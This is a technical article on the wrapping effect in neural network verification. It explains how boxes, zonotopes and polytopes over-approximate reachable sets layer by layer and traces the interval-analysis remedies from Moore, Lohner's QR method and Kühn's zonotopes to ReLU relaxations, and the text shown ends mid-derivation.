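# The wrapping effect and the growth of over-approximation when neural network reachable sets are chained layer by layer

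## Reachable sets, simple enclosures and cuts in a network

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish what a trained network can and cannot output. Testing covers only the inputs that someone tries, whereas a verifier, the program that carries out the proof, covers a whole region of inputs at once, such as every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel. One common method takes the region through the network layer by layer. At each layer the verifier computes a set that contains every value the layer can take, then it compares the last set with the outputs that the user accepts. The exact sets soon become too complicated to handle, so the verifier uses simpler, larger ones. These contain points that no input produces, and the next layer transforms the spurious points along with the real ones. Repeatedly enclosing transformed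 sets in simple shapes can make the sets swell, which numerical analysts call the wrapping effect.

### Networks, reachable sets and soundness

A feed-forward network alternates an affine map with a simple nonlinear function. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write layer $i$ as

$$z_i = \sigma(W_i z_{i-1} + b_i), \qquad z_0 = x,$$

where $x$ is the input, $W_i$ a matrix of weights and $b_i$ a vector of biases. Here $\sigma$ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces each negative entry by zero: $\mathrm{ReLU}(t) = \max(t, 0)$. The last layer often omits it. With $f_i$ for the function that layer $i$ computes, a network of $L$ layers is the composition $f = f_L \circ \dots \circ f_1$.

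Let the input of a network $f$ range over a set $X$. The reachable set of a layer is the set of all values that its neurons can then take, and the reachable set of the last layer is $f(X)$. An over-approximation is any set that contains the reachable set. The user wants to know whether $f(X) \subseteq Y$, where $Y$ is the set of acceptable outputs. If the verifier computes an over-approximation $\hat R \supseteq f(X)$ and $\hat R \subseteq Y$, then $f(X) \subseteq Y$ and the property holds. If $\hat R \not\subseteq Y$, the check is inconclusive, because the network may never produce the points of $\hat R$ that lie outside $Y$. A method is sound if it reports a property as proved only when the property holds.

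A small network from Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, shows such a failure. Two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ each range over $[-1, 1.1]$, and

$$n_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 2x_2), \quad n_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-2x_1 + x_2), \quad n_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2),$$

$$n_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2n_1 + 2n_2 - n_3).$$

Bounding each neuron separately gives an upper bound of 3.1 for both $n_1$ and $n_2$ and a lower bound of 0 for $n_3$, so the upper bound for $n_4$ is $6.2 + 6.2 - 0 = 12.4$. The true maximum is 6.2, at $x_1 = -1$ and $x_2 = 1.1$. No single input brings both $n_1$ and $n_2$ to 3.1. The intervals are therefore too loose to prove that $n_4$ stays below 12, although it does. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) calls this kind of outcome a false alarm.

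Verifiers approximate $f(X)$ because computing it exactly is hard. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2025) notes that the exact computation is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so the worst-case running time of any known exact method grows exponentially. Floating-point rounding can make even an approximate method unsound. To prevent this, PyRAT, a verification tool from the French research organisation CEA, can round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. This mode runs only on the CPU, and users can switch it off for speed. The mathematics below assumes exact real numbers.

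### Boxes, zonotopes and polytopes

A box is a product of intervals, one for each neuron. In two dimensions, $[0,2] \times [-1,1]$ is a box with centre $(1,0)$ and half-width 1 in each direction. The interval hull of a set is the smallest box that contains it. For example, the segment from $(0,0)$ to $(2,1)$ has the interval hull $[0,2] \times [0,1]$.

A zonotope is the image of a cube under an affine map. One writes it as a centre $c$ plus a sum of vectors $g_1, \dots, g_p$, the generators, each multiplied by a noise symbol $\varepsilon_j$ that ranges over $[-1,1]$:

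$$Z = \{\, c + \varepsilon_1 g_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_p g_p \;:\; \varepsilon_j \in [-1,1] \,\}.$$

Take $c = (0,0)$, $g_1 = (2,1)$ and $g_2 = (0,1)$. The points $(2\varepsilon_1,\ \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2)$ fill a parallelogram with corners $(2,2)$, $(2,0)$, $(-2,-2)$ and $(-2,0)$. Both coordinates contain $\varepsilon_1$, so they are correlated. For example, when the first equals 2, the second lies between 0 and 2. The interval hull's half-width in each coordinate is the sum of the absolute values of the generators' entries, so the hull is the square $[-2,2] \times [-2,2]$. Its area is 16, against 8 for the parallelogram. Rewriting the square as a zonotope with generators $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$ does not restore the correlation, because these generators carry two new noise symbols.

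A polytope is a bounded set given by finitely many linear inequalities, such as the triangle $z_1 \ge 0$, $z_2 \ge 0$, $z_1 + z_2 \le 1$. Every box and every zonotope is a polytope, but this triangle is not a zonotope because it has no centre of symmetry. One can also describe a polytope by its vertices, which for the triangle are $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$.

The shapes differ considerably in how much computation they require. Suppose a layer has $n$ neurons and the next affine map has an $m \times n$ matrix $W$.

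| Shape | Numbers to store | Multiplications to map it through $W$ | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | $2n$ | $2mn$ | interval hull of the image |
| Zonotope with $p$ generators | $n(p+1)$ | $mn(p+1)$ | exact image |
| Polytope with $v$ known vertices | $nv$ | $mnv$ | exact image |
| Polytope with $s$ inequalities | $s(n+1)$ | depends on $W$ (see below) | exact image |

The affine map $x \mapsto Wx + b$ generally turns a box with centre $c$ and half-widths $r$ into a set that is not a box. The box with centre $Wc + b$ and half-widths $|W| r$ encloses this set, where $|W|$ holds the absolute values of the weights. The image of a zonotope with centre $c$ and generators $g_j$ is itself a zonotope, with centre $Wc + b$ and generators $W g_j$.

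Polytopes are awkward because both of their descriptions, by vertices and by inequalities, can become very large. Applying an affine map $y = Wz + b$ to vertices is easy, but a box in $n$ dimensions already has $2^n$ of them. With inequalities $Cz \le d$ and an invertible $W$, one substitutes $z = W^{-1}(y - b)$. If $W$ maps different points to the same point, as it must when the next layer is narrower, one has to eliminate variables, and the number of inequalities can grow exponentially. For example, the set of all $(z,t)$ with $|z_i| \le t_i$ and $t_1 + \dots + t_n \le 1$ needs $2n+1$ inequalities. Dropping the $t_i$, which is a linear map, leaves $|z_1| + \dots + |z_n| \le 1$, which needs $2^n$.

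*Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) experiments with small networks that have seven layers of 200 neurons each. A box for one such layer takes 400 numbers. If the input is an MNIST image (a handwritten digit of $28 \times 28$ pixels) and each pixel varies independently, a zonotope for the first layer before its ReLU has 784 generators and takes 157,000 numbers. Applying a $200 \times 200$ matrix then takes 80,000 multiplications for a box and about 31 million for a zonotope of that size. A ReLU step maps a box exactly onto another box, but its image of a zonotope is generally not a zonotope, and enclosing that image in a new zonotope adds generators.

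### Cuts, interface sets and re-abstraction

A cut is a hidden layer $k$ that divides the network into a first part $f_{1:k}$ and a second part $f_{k+1:L}$, so that $f = f_{k+1:L} \circ f_{1:k}$. The verifier analyses the second part starting from an interface set $I$, which describes layer $k$. For the result to be sound, $I$ must contain $f_{1:k}(X)$. Then, if every point of $I$ leads to an acceptable output, so does every point of $X$. Re-abstraction means replacing a computed set, such as a zonotope, with a simpler set that contains it, such as its interval hull.

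A cut by itself need not cost anything. Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification*, observe that if a verifier computes each layer's set only from the sets before it, then running it up to layer $k$ and restarting it from the full result gives the same answer as one uninterrupted run. The loss comes in when something simpler than the full result crosses the cut. (Some verifiers also look back at the layers before the cut while they bound the layers after it. For these even a faithful handover can lose precision.)

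The phrase "layer by layer" can refer to three different practices. Interval bound propagation (IBP) carries a box through the network and re-abstracts after every layer by computing a new box. Other methods re-abstract only at chosen cuts. Fischer and colleagues, for example, propagate zonotopes and box them only at the one or few layers where they want a stored set. A verifier can also carry one symbolic description from input to output, such as a zonotope whose noise symbols still refer to the original input variables at the last layer. The ReLU steps still require approximations, so the result is not exact, but there is no separate re-abstraction step that discards correlations.

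The choice between a zonotope and a box can determine whether a proof succeeds. In an illustration by Fischer and colleagues, a zonotope at a hidden layer lies wholly on the correct side of the classifier's decision boundary, while its interval hull crosses the boundary. Verification therefore fails with the box, even though it succeeds with the zonotope for the same network and input region.

### Why anyone cuts a network

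The simplest reason to cut a network is its size. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, wanted to check an Audi network that computes a car's next waypoint from camera images. Because networks of this type can have millions of neurons, they analysed only the layers close to the output. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers*, face a tighter limit. They use an Ising machine, special hardware that searches over a limited number of binary variables. They therefore propose to bound the first part of the network on an ordinary computer and pass the resulting box to the Ising machine, which handles only the second part. The result remains sound, but the method is no longer guaranteed to prove every true property. On ordinary hardware, memory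 imposes a similar limit, as the figures for zonotopes above suggest.

The verification of a network's second part can also be reused. To show that a classifier withstands arbitrary changes inside any $2 \times 2$ patch of an MNIST image, a verifier has to check 729 patch positions. Fischer and colleagues first certify a box at layer $k$, called a template, in which every point leads to the correct class. For each patch, the verifier then computes the set at layer $k$ and stops there if the template contains it. This containment test largely explains why interface sets are so often boxes. Checking whether a set lies inside a box takes about two comparisons per neuron, whereas checking containment in a general zonotope is infeasible in high dimensions. If the interval hull of a zonotope is too large to certify, Fischer and colleagues shrink it until it passes. The shrunken box may not contain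 the original zonotope, in which case it is useful only for other input regions whose sets fit inside it.

How much time this saves depends heavily on the network. If a fraction $\rho$ of the queries match and all layers take equal time, reuse avoids a share $\rho (L-k)/L$ of the work, minus the time spent making and checking templates. In a seven-layer network with one template at layer 2, Fischer and colleagues found matches for 85.6% of patches on MNIST but only 27.1% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. By this formula, the saving is at most 61% on MNIST and 19% on CIFAR-10. Das and colleagues trace the variation to unstable neurons, which are ReLU neurons whose input interval contains both negative and positive values. A neuron that is unstable for any set inside a template is also unstable for the template. If the queries differ much in which neurons are unstable, a template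 wide enough for all of them is probably too coarse to certify. Their method, which chooses the template layers automatically and omits templates where they would not save time, was on average 1.13 times as fast as the earlier technique, so the remaining gains look modest.

Cuts also make it possible to check parts of a network in parallel and to update a proof piece by piece. Cheng and Yan store a set $S_i$ for every layer from a finished proof. After the network has been retrained slightly, they check separately for each layer that the new $f_i$ still maps $S_{i-1}$ into $S_i$, so the checks can run at the same time. One can also store the sets only at selected layers, but the checks are then larger. In tests on a one-tenth scale model vehicle, the new proof took as little as 0.16% of the original time. The same logic applies when different parties supply the parts. *Compositional Verification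 for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) describes a contract in which one component guarantees a condition $A$ and the other must satisfy the required property whenever $A$ holds. For a network divided at a cut, $A$ is the statement that the values at the cut lie in the interface set.

All of this works only if the interface set is tight enough for the second part of the network to pass verification. Cheng and colleagues found that bounding each neuron by its minimum and maximum was often not enough, even though they took these values from training data and relied on a runtime monitor to catch anything outside the set. In some cases they also bounded the difference between neighbouring neurons, which turns the box into a polytope. Whether such extra bounds are needed, and whether they suffice, depends on how much larger the computed output set is than the true one and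 on what causes the difference. Soundness does not determine either.

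## How wrapping arises in interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic computes with ranges instead of single numbers, and with boxes instead of single vectors. A chain of such computations can lose a great deal of precision even if every box is the smallest one that encloses its set. Applying a single $2 \times 2$ matrix twice can already produce this effect.

### Two steps with one matrix

Let

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

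act on the box $[-1,1]^2$. It maps $(x_1, x_2)$ to $y_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $y_2 = x_1 - x_2$, and the image of the box is a diamond with corners $(2,0)$, $(0,2)$, $(-2,0)$ and $(0,-2)$. The interval hull of the diamond is $[-2,2]^2$. For each coordinate taken alone this is exact, because $y_1$ and $y_2$ do take every value between $-2$ and 2. The hull has twice the area of the diamond, however, and the extra points include $(2,2)$. To produce that point, an input would need $x_1 + x_2 = 2$ and $x_1 - x_2 = 2$, hence $x_1 = 2$, which lies outside the box.

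Applying $W$ again turns the true set into the square $[-2,2]^2$, because $W^2 = 2I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The boxed computation starts from the hull instead of the diamond, and $W$ sends the spurious corner $(2,2)$ to $(4,0)$. The new hull is $[-4,4]^2$, twice as wide as the true set in each coordinate. After ten steps the true set is $[-32,32]^2$ and the computed box is $[-1024,1024]^2$. Keeping the exact set throughout and boxing it only at the end would lose nothing in this example.

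### Why the excess grows exponentially

Each boxed step multiplies the half-widths $r$ by $|W|$, the matrix of absolute values of the entries of $W$, so after $n$ steps they are $|W|^n r$. The true set after $n$ steps is the image of the original box under $W^n$, so the smallest box containing it has half-widths $|W^n| r$.

The two expressions differ in whether one takes absolute values before or after multiplying. Each entry of $W^n$ is a sum, over all paths through the $n$ steps, of the product of the entries of $W$ along the path. Products of opposite sign can cancel in this sum, but in $|W|^n$ every product is nonnegative, so nothing cancels. In the example, the upper right entry of $W^2$ is $1 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot (-1) = 0$, whereas in $|W|^2$ it is 2. If $W$ has no negative entries, then $|W|^n = |W^n|$ and boxing after every step still gives the exact hull at the end.

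The long-run rates follow from the spectral radius $\rho(W)$, the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue of $W$. The powers $W^n$ shrink to zero exactly when $\rho(W) < 1$. Since no entry of $|W^n|$ exceeds the corresponding entry of $|W|^n$, $\rho(W) \le \rho(|W|)$, and 1 can lie strictly between them. For the matrix above, the two values are $\sqrt 2$ and 2. A rotation by an acute angle $\alpha$ has spectral radius 1 because it only turns the set, but Neumaier (2002), in *Taylor forms*, calculates that its matrix of absolute values has spectral radius $\cos\alpha + \sin\alpha$. At 45° this is $\sqrt 2$.

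Neumaier also shows that even a tiny initial error grows at this rate. Because $|W|$ has no negative entries, it has a nonnegative eigenvector $u$ with eigenvalue $q = \rho(|W|)$. If the half-widths are at least $\delta u$ at some step, they are at least $q^t \delta u$ after $t$ more steps. With repeated rotation by 45°, a rounding error of $10^{-16}$ exceeds 1 after 107 steps.

Dividing a full rotation into smaller steps increases the over-approximation. Four turns of 90° return a square to its original position without enlarging it. Eight turns of 45° enlarge its sides by a factor of 16, and 360 turns of 1° by a factor of about 480. As the steps shrink further, the factor approaches $e^{2\pi} \approx 535$.

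Revol (2023), in *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect*, gives an example from signal processing. A digital filter computes

$$x_n = 1.8\,x_{n-1} - 0.9\,x_{n-2} + 0.047\,(u_{n-2} + u_{n-1} + u_n),$$

with $x_0 = 0$, $x_1$ anywhere in $[1, 1.1]$ and every input $u_n$ in $[9.95, 10.05]$. In matrix form, each step multiplies the pair $(x_{n-2}, x_{n-1})$ by

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -0.9 & 1.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

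and adds a term for the input. The spectral radius of $A$ is about 0.949, so the filter is stable, and Revol's runs with random inputs settle near 14. In interval arithmetic the widths $w_n$ obey

$$w_n = 1.8\,w_{n-1} + 0.9\,w_{n-2} + 0.0141.$$

The minus sign has become a plus sign because subtracting one interval from another adds their widths. The spectral radius of $|A|$ is about 2.208. The computed width is 117 at step 10, about $3.2 \cdot 10^5$ at step 20 and about $10^{33}$ at step 100. Adding up the effect of each uncertain quantity through the powers of $A$ shows that the true range always stays narrower than 0.6. The filter works well, but the interval bounds are too wide to show it.

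### Wrapping and the dependency problem

Interval arithmetic treats each occurrence of a variable as independent. The resulting overestimation is called the dependency problem. *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs* (Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov, 2005) illustrates it with $x/(1+x)$ for $x$ in $[1,2]$. The true range is $[1/2, 2/3]$, but interval arithmetic gives $[1,2]/[2,3] = [1/3, 1]$. The lower bound 1/3 combines $x = 1$ in the numerator with $x = 2$ in the denominator. Rewriting the function as $1 - 1/(1+x)$, where $x$ occurs only once, gives the exact range.

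Neher and colleagues illustrate wrapping with a square rotated by 45°. Each variable occurs only once in the formula for each new coordinate, so interval arithmetic bounds each coordinate exactly. The resulting box still has twice the area of the rotated square. They conclude that this excess comes from using a box to enclose a shape that is not a box, rather than from dependency. Neumaier, by contrast, classifies wrapping as a special form of dependence that arises in long sequences of nested operations.

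The two views largely agree once one counts the steps. With a single step no variable repeats. With two steps of the matrix $W$ above, the first coordinate is

$$z_1 = y_1 + y_2 = (x_1 + x_2) + (x_1 - x_2),$$

in which both variables occur twice. Evaluating the brackets separately gives $[-2,2] + [-2,2] = [-4,4]$, while the simplified formula $2x_1$ gives $[-2,2]$. When boxes are chained, then, the loss from wrapping is the loss from dependency in the written-out formula. The loose bound in Cheng and Yan's small network arises in the same way. In one dimension only dependency can occur, because a continuous function maps an interval onto an interval and there is no shape to lose.

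Wrapping also occurs with shapes other than boxes. *Rigorously Computed Orbits of Dynamical Systems without the Wrapping Effect* (Kühn, 1998) describes it for balls, whose radius grows with $\|W\|^n$ while the true set grows only with $\|W^n\|$. Here $\|\cdot\|$ is the largest factor by which a matrix stretches a vector. For example, applying the map $(x_1, x_2) \mapsto (2x_2,\ x_1/2)$ twice returns every point to its place, yet enclosing the image of a disc in a new disc doubles the radius at every step. Boxes add no over-approximation for this map, because its matrix has no negative entries. The amount of over-approximation depends on how well the shape fits the particular map.

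### From Moore to Kühn

Numerical analysts discovered the effect while solving differential equations. A validated solver computes guaranteed bounds on the solution of such an equation. It advances in short time steps, encloses all possible states after each step and starts the next step from that enclosure. Ramon Moore observed in 1965 that these enclosures can swell, and treated the problem in his 1966 book *Interval Analysis*. His standard example, which Neher and colleagues reproduce, is the equation $u_1' = u_2$, $u_2' = -u_1$, whose solutions move in circles. A solver that boxes the states after very short steps enlarges the enclosure by a factor close to 535 in every revolution. According to Kühn, interval methods acquired a lasting reputation for exponential overestimation.

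Moore proposed changing the coordinate system during the computation in a 1965 paper, and other researchers tried ellipsoids and general polytopes. In *How to fight the wrapping effect* (1986), Nickel studied the causes and consequences of wrapping to find ways to eliminate it. Rudolf Lohner's 1988 doctoral thesis contained the QR method, which his program AWA made available for practical use. In 1998, Kühn showed that this method can fail exponentially and proposed zonotopes instead.

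Lohner's *On the Ubiquity of the Wrapping Effect* (2001) extended the discussion beyond differential equations. Revol's account of that work lists difference equations, triangular systems of linear equations and automatic differentiation. These computations share the iteration $x_{n+1} = A_n x_n + b_n$, where the matrix may change at every step. The affine parts of a neural network follow the same pattern. Research on wrapping in differential equations continues. *A Novel Approach to Initial Value Problems* (Zhang and Yap, 2025) introduces a new solver and describes earlier ones under the heading "In the Shadow of Lohner's AWA".

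### Moving coordinates and the QR method

A box fits badly when its sides point in the wrong directions, so one remedy is to turn the sides. Suppose each step computes $x_j = W x_{j-1} + z_j$, where $z_j$ is a small new error in a box with half-widths $e_j$. The solver stores the set as $c_j + B_j s$, where $c_j$ is the centre, $B_j$ is an invertible matrix and $s$ ranges over a box with half-widths $r_j$. The columns of $B_j$ are the directions of the sides. Substituting this form into the step gives

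$$r_j = |B_j^{-1} W B_{j-1}|\, r_{j-1} + |B_j^{-1}|\, e_j.$$

*On the Blunting Method in Verified Integration of ODEs* (Nedialkov, Jackson and Neher, 2016) compares several choices of $B_j$. With $B_j = I$, the box keeps its original directions and the old error grows with $|W|$, as before.

The parallelepiped method sets $B_j = W B_{j-1}$. The matrix in front of $r_{j-1}$ is then the identity, so the solver carries the old error forward without wrapping. New errors cause trouble if $W$ shears the set or stretches it unequally, because the columns of $B_j$ then gradually turn towards the same direction and the parallelepiped becomes thin and slanted. Its directions are fixed, so it has to become very long to enclose even a small new error. The method works well for pure rotations, but otherwise $B_j$ often becomes nearly singular and the computation breaks down.

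Lohner's QR method keeps the directions perpendicular. At each step the solver

1. computes the matrix $W B_{j-1}$;
2. factors it as $Q_j R_j$, where the columns of $Q_j$ are perpendicular unit vectors and $R_j$ is upper triangular, meaning that all entries below the diagonal are zero;
3. sets $B_j = Q_j$ and updates the half-widths by $r_j = |R_j|\, r_{j-1} + |Q_j^{\mathsf T}|\, e_j$.

In the two-step example, $W = Q_1 R_1$ with $Q_1 = W/\sqrt 2$ and $R_1 = \sqrt 2\, I$. After the first step, the enclosure is a square rotated by 45°, which is exactly the diamond. For the second step, $W Q_1 = \sqrt 2\, I$, so $Q_2 = I$ and the result is the exact set $[-2,2]^2$.

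The method gains from the triangular form. The eigenvalues of a triangular matrix are its diagonal entries, so $|R_j|$ has the same spectral radius as $R_j$, and removing signs no longer changes the rate. Nedialkov and Jackson (2001), in *Some Recent Advances in Validated Methods for IVP's for ODE's*, noticed that steps 1 and 2 are also a standard algorithm for finding the eigenvalues of $W$. If $W$ is invertible and its eigenvalues have distinct absolute values, they prove that $\rho(|R_j|)$ tends to $\rho(W)$. Revol quotes a width bound from their work for matrices that have a full set of eigenvectors. If $P$ is the matrix that diagonalises $W$, the initial box with widths $w_0$ contributes at most

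$$\operatorname{cond}(P)\, \rho(W)^n\, w_0$$

to the width after $n$ steps, and a further term covers the errors that enter along the way. The condition number $\operatorname{cond}(P) = \|P\| \|P^{-1}\|$ is at least 1 and becomes large when the eigenvectors are nearly parallel. It multiplies the bound once, whereas in Revol's bound for perpendicular coordinates that stay fixed it appears to the power $n$.

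Revol's filter has two complex eigenvalues of equal absolute value, so the limit theorem does not cover it. The QR recursion still gives bounded widths in exact arithmetic. The products of the diagonal entries of the $R_j$ measure how $A^n$ changes lengths and areas. For the filter, the product of the first diagonal entries and the product of the second each shrink by an average factor of 0.949 per step.

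Revol's experiments on larger matrices gave much less favourable results. She generated matrices of size $10 \times 10$ and $100 \times 100$ with $\rho(A) < 1$ and $\rho(|A|) > 1$, and the widths from every method that changes coordinates, including QR, diverged after roughly 30 to 50 steps. She attributes this partly to the extra interval operations that a change of coordinates requires. The formula in her paper may be another reason. It factors $R_n Q_n$ to obtain the next $Q$, whereas Nedialkov and colleagues factor $W Q_{j-1}$. With her formula the transformed matrix is generally not triangular, so the favourable bound need not apply. If her program used the same formula, the experiments probably understate what Lohner's method can do.

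### Kühn's zonotopes

The QR method can greatly overestimate the reachable set when the matrix changes from step to step. Kühn gives a sequence of six maps of the plane that together return every point to where it started: a horizontal shear and its inverse, a horizontal stretch by 2, a vertical shear and its inverse, and a horizontal compression by 2. If the initial set is the square $[-1,1]^2$, the QR method encloses the sheared square in a slanted rectangle, and after the inverse shear the enclosure is $[-1,1] \times [-2,2]$. The stretch turns it into $[-2,2]^2$. The vertical shear and its inverse then double the width, and the compression halves it. The final enclosure is $[-2,2]^2$, twice as wide as the true set in each direction. Repeating the sequence until 1,000 maps have been applied enlarges the enclosure by a factor of about $10^{50}$.

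Kühn's remedy is to allow more directions than the space has dimensions. He stores the set as a zonotope whose generators form $m$ blocks $A_1, \dots, A_m$, each with as many generators as there are dimensions. A linear map multiplies every block by $W$ and adds no over-approximation. Each step also adds a block $E$ for the new errors, so the solver needs order reduction, which encloses the zonotope in one with fewer generators. Kühn does this by replacing some blocks with their common interval hull.

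Boxing a set adds an excess roughly proportional to its size, so the solver should box small blocks often and large blocks rarely. Under Kühn's rule for two blocks, if $E$ and $WA_1$ together are no larger than $WA_2$, the solver boxes $E$ and $WA_1$ into a new first block and does not box $WA_2$. Otherwise, it boxes everything into the second block and empties the first. If $W$ is the identity and each step adds an error of size 1, the sizes of the two blocks are $(0,1)$, $(1,1)$, $(0,3)$, $(1,3)$, $(2,3)$, $(3,3)$, $(0,7)$ and so on. The solver boxes the whole set at steps 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31, at intervals that keep doubling. With more blocks, the same idea applies at several levels, and Kühn calls the procedure the cascade reduction.

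He proves that if the new errors have size at most $\delta$ and all products of successive matrices stay bounded, the distance between the reduced and the unreduced zonotope after $n$ steps is at most

$$\delta\, c_1 \exp\!\left(c_2\, n^{1/m}\right),$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ do not depend on $n$. For $m = 1$ this is ordinary exponential growth. For $m = 3$ and $n = 1000$, the exponent contains 10 in place of 1,000. Computing time and memory grow in proportion to $m$, and Kühn considers values between 3 and 15 typical. With $m = 10$, his enclosures for the six-map sequence showed no visible overestimation over 1,000 steps. The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, and it measures only the excess from order reduction. Errors from replacing a nonlinear map by a linear one come on top.

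Two related methods keep more information in symbolic form. Affine arithmetic carries the noise symbols of a zonotope through each operation, and Taylor models use polynomials in the original variables plus a small interval that bounds the remainder.

### Where neural networks differ

Neumaier drops the condition that all steps have the same dimension, so the definition of wrapping carries over to networks. For an input box with half-widths $r$ and a chain of affine layers with matrices $W_1, \dots, W_L$, which may be rectangular, enclosing the set in a box after every layer gives half-widths $|W_L| \cdots |W_1|\, r$, while the hull of the true set has half-widths $|W_L \cdots W_1|\, r$.

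The theory behind the remedies carries over less well. Powers of a matrix and its spectral radius are defined only for square matrices, so they cannot describe a step from 784 inputs to 200 neurons. The parallelepiped method needs $W B_{j-1}$ to be invertible, which is impossible when $W$ is rectangular. A rectangular matrix still has a QR factorisation, but the factorisation is no longer connected to eigenvalues. Even if all layers have the same width, the matrix changes from layer to layer, as it does in the sequence on which the QR method fails. Factorisation also requires much more computation for wide layers, since it takes on the order of $d^3$ operations for $d$ neurons, or about 8 million for a layer of 200 and $10^{12}$ for a layer of 10,000. Zonotopes adapt more easily, since a rectangular matrix also maps a zonotope exactly onto a zonotope, but the products of a trained network's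 matrices are not guaranteed to stay as small as Kühn's theorem requires.

The nonlinear part causes a more serious difficulty. Kühn's method assumes that each map is close to linear on the set, and it bounds the difference with the mean value theorem. For a smooth function on an interval of half-width $r$, the error of a linear approximation shrinks with $r^2$, so it becomes negligible relative to the set when the set is small. Kühn's test of a nonlinear map, the Hénon map, starts from a ball of radius $10^{-6}$. ReLU has a kink at zero, and its best affine approximation on $[-r, r]$, $t/2 + r/4$, has a maximum error of $r/4$. This error shrinks only in proportion to $r$, so it never becomes negligible relative to the interval. Shrinking the input region can reduce the number of unstable neurons, but it does not make ReLU any closer to linear around zero.

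Kühn points out that one can replace derivatives by slopes, which exist even at a kink. For an unstable neuron the slope can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so each weight leading into it becomes an interval from zero to the full weight. Revol's preliminary experiments suggest how much such uncertainty can widen the result. When she gave the matrix entries widths of only a thousandth of their size, after fewer than five steps the result was millions of times wider than with exact entries.

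## What one layer adds to a box, a zonotope and a polytope

A layer applies an affine map and then ReLU. A box gains spurious points at the affine step and none at ReLU. Zonotopes and polytopes represent the result of the affine step exactly, so they gain spurious points only at ReLU.

### The affine step

When the input set is a box, the affine step gives each neuron its exact range, so the output box's only error is that it includes combinations of values that cannot occur together. Albarghouthi's textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives two examples. If a layer copies its input $x \in [0,1]$ into two neurons, the reachable set is the diagonal segment from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, but the box is the whole unit square. If a network adds $x$ and $-x$, its output is always 0, but interval arithmetic returns $[-1,1]$ for $x \in [0,1]$.

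In wide layers, the box contains an enormous number of impossible combinations of neuron values. *Make Interval Bound Propagation Great Again* (Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues, 2024) studies random orthogonal matrices, which turn or reflect a set without changing its size, and shows that the interval hull of a turned cube in $n$ dimensions is about $\sqrt{2n/\pi}$ times as wide as the cube. For 200 neurons the factor is 11.3. Each neuron does take values that far apart, but the turned cube keeps its original volume, so the hull has roughly $10^{210}$ times the volume of the set it encloses. The weights of a trained network are not random, so the figure only gives an idea of the scale.

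The affine step maps a zonotope exactly, and it preserves more than the set of values. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) state in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* that fixing the values of some noise symbols before or after the map gives the same set. The new zonotope therefore preserves the information about which inputs lead to which values. In the example with $x$ and $-x$, a verifier writes $x = 0.5 + 0.5\varepsilon_1$ and $-x = -0.5 - 0.5\varepsilon_1$, and the sum is exactly 0.

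The affine step is also exact for polytopes, although the description of the image can become very long. A linear program avoids this by keeping both the old values $z$ and the new values $y$ as variables and adding the equations $y = Wz + b$. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) compares methods that enclose the graph of a network's function in a convex set. All of them except IBP treat affine layers exactly.

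### ReLU and the smallest parallelogram

ReLU never decreases, so it maps an interval $[l,u]$ exactly onto $[\max(l,0), \max(u,0)]$. Because it acts on each neuron separately, it also maps a box exactly onto a box. According to Lemesle and colleagues, PyRAT uses this by running boxes alongside its other shapes by default and intersecting the results after a ReLU layer.

An interval does not record which input produced which output. For an unstable neuron, whose input $x$ ranges over $[l,u]$ with $l < 0 < u$, the graph of $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ consists of a segment from $(l,0)$ to $(0,0)$ and another from $(0,0)$ to $(u,u)$. The box rule encloses this graph in the rectangle $[l,u] \times [0,u]$, which allows the output $u$ even for the input $l$.

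A zonotope can link $y$ to $x$ through shared noise symbols. This is exact for stable neurons. If $l \ge 0$, the output equals the input, and if $u \le 0$, the verifier sets the neuron's centre and all its generator entries to zero. For an unstable neuron, the verifier encloses the graph in a parallelogram with two vertical sides and two sides of slope $\lambda$. *PaRoT* (2020), which presents a framework for training robust networks, looks for the parallelogram of smallest area for ReLU and other activation functions.

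For ReLU the calculation is short. Take a slope $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The difference $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \lambda x$ equals $-\lambda x$ for negative $x$ and $(1-\lambda)x$ for positive $x$. Its minimum is 0, at $x = 0$, and its maximum is either $\lambda|l|$ at the left end or $(1-\lambda)u$ at the right end. The vertical sides must therefore have length

$$\max\big(\lambda |l|,\ (1-\lambda)u\big).$$

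The width $u - l$ does not depend on $\lambda$, so the smallest area has the shortest vertical sides. As $\lambda$ increases, $\lambda|l|$ rises and $(1-\lambda)u$ falls, so the maximum is smallest where they are equal:

$$\lambda |l| = (1-\lambda)u \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{u}{u-l}.$$

Slopes outside $[0,1]$ need longer vertical sides. With the best slope, these sides have length $u|l|/(u-l)$. The lower side is the line $y = \lambda x$, and the upper side is $y = \lambda(x-l)$, which joins the two ends of the graph. A new noise symbol $\varepsilon_{\text{new}}$ covers the distance between them:

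$$y = \lambda x + \mu + \mu\,\varepsilon_{\text{new}}, \qquad \mu = \frac{u|l|}{2(u-l)}.$$

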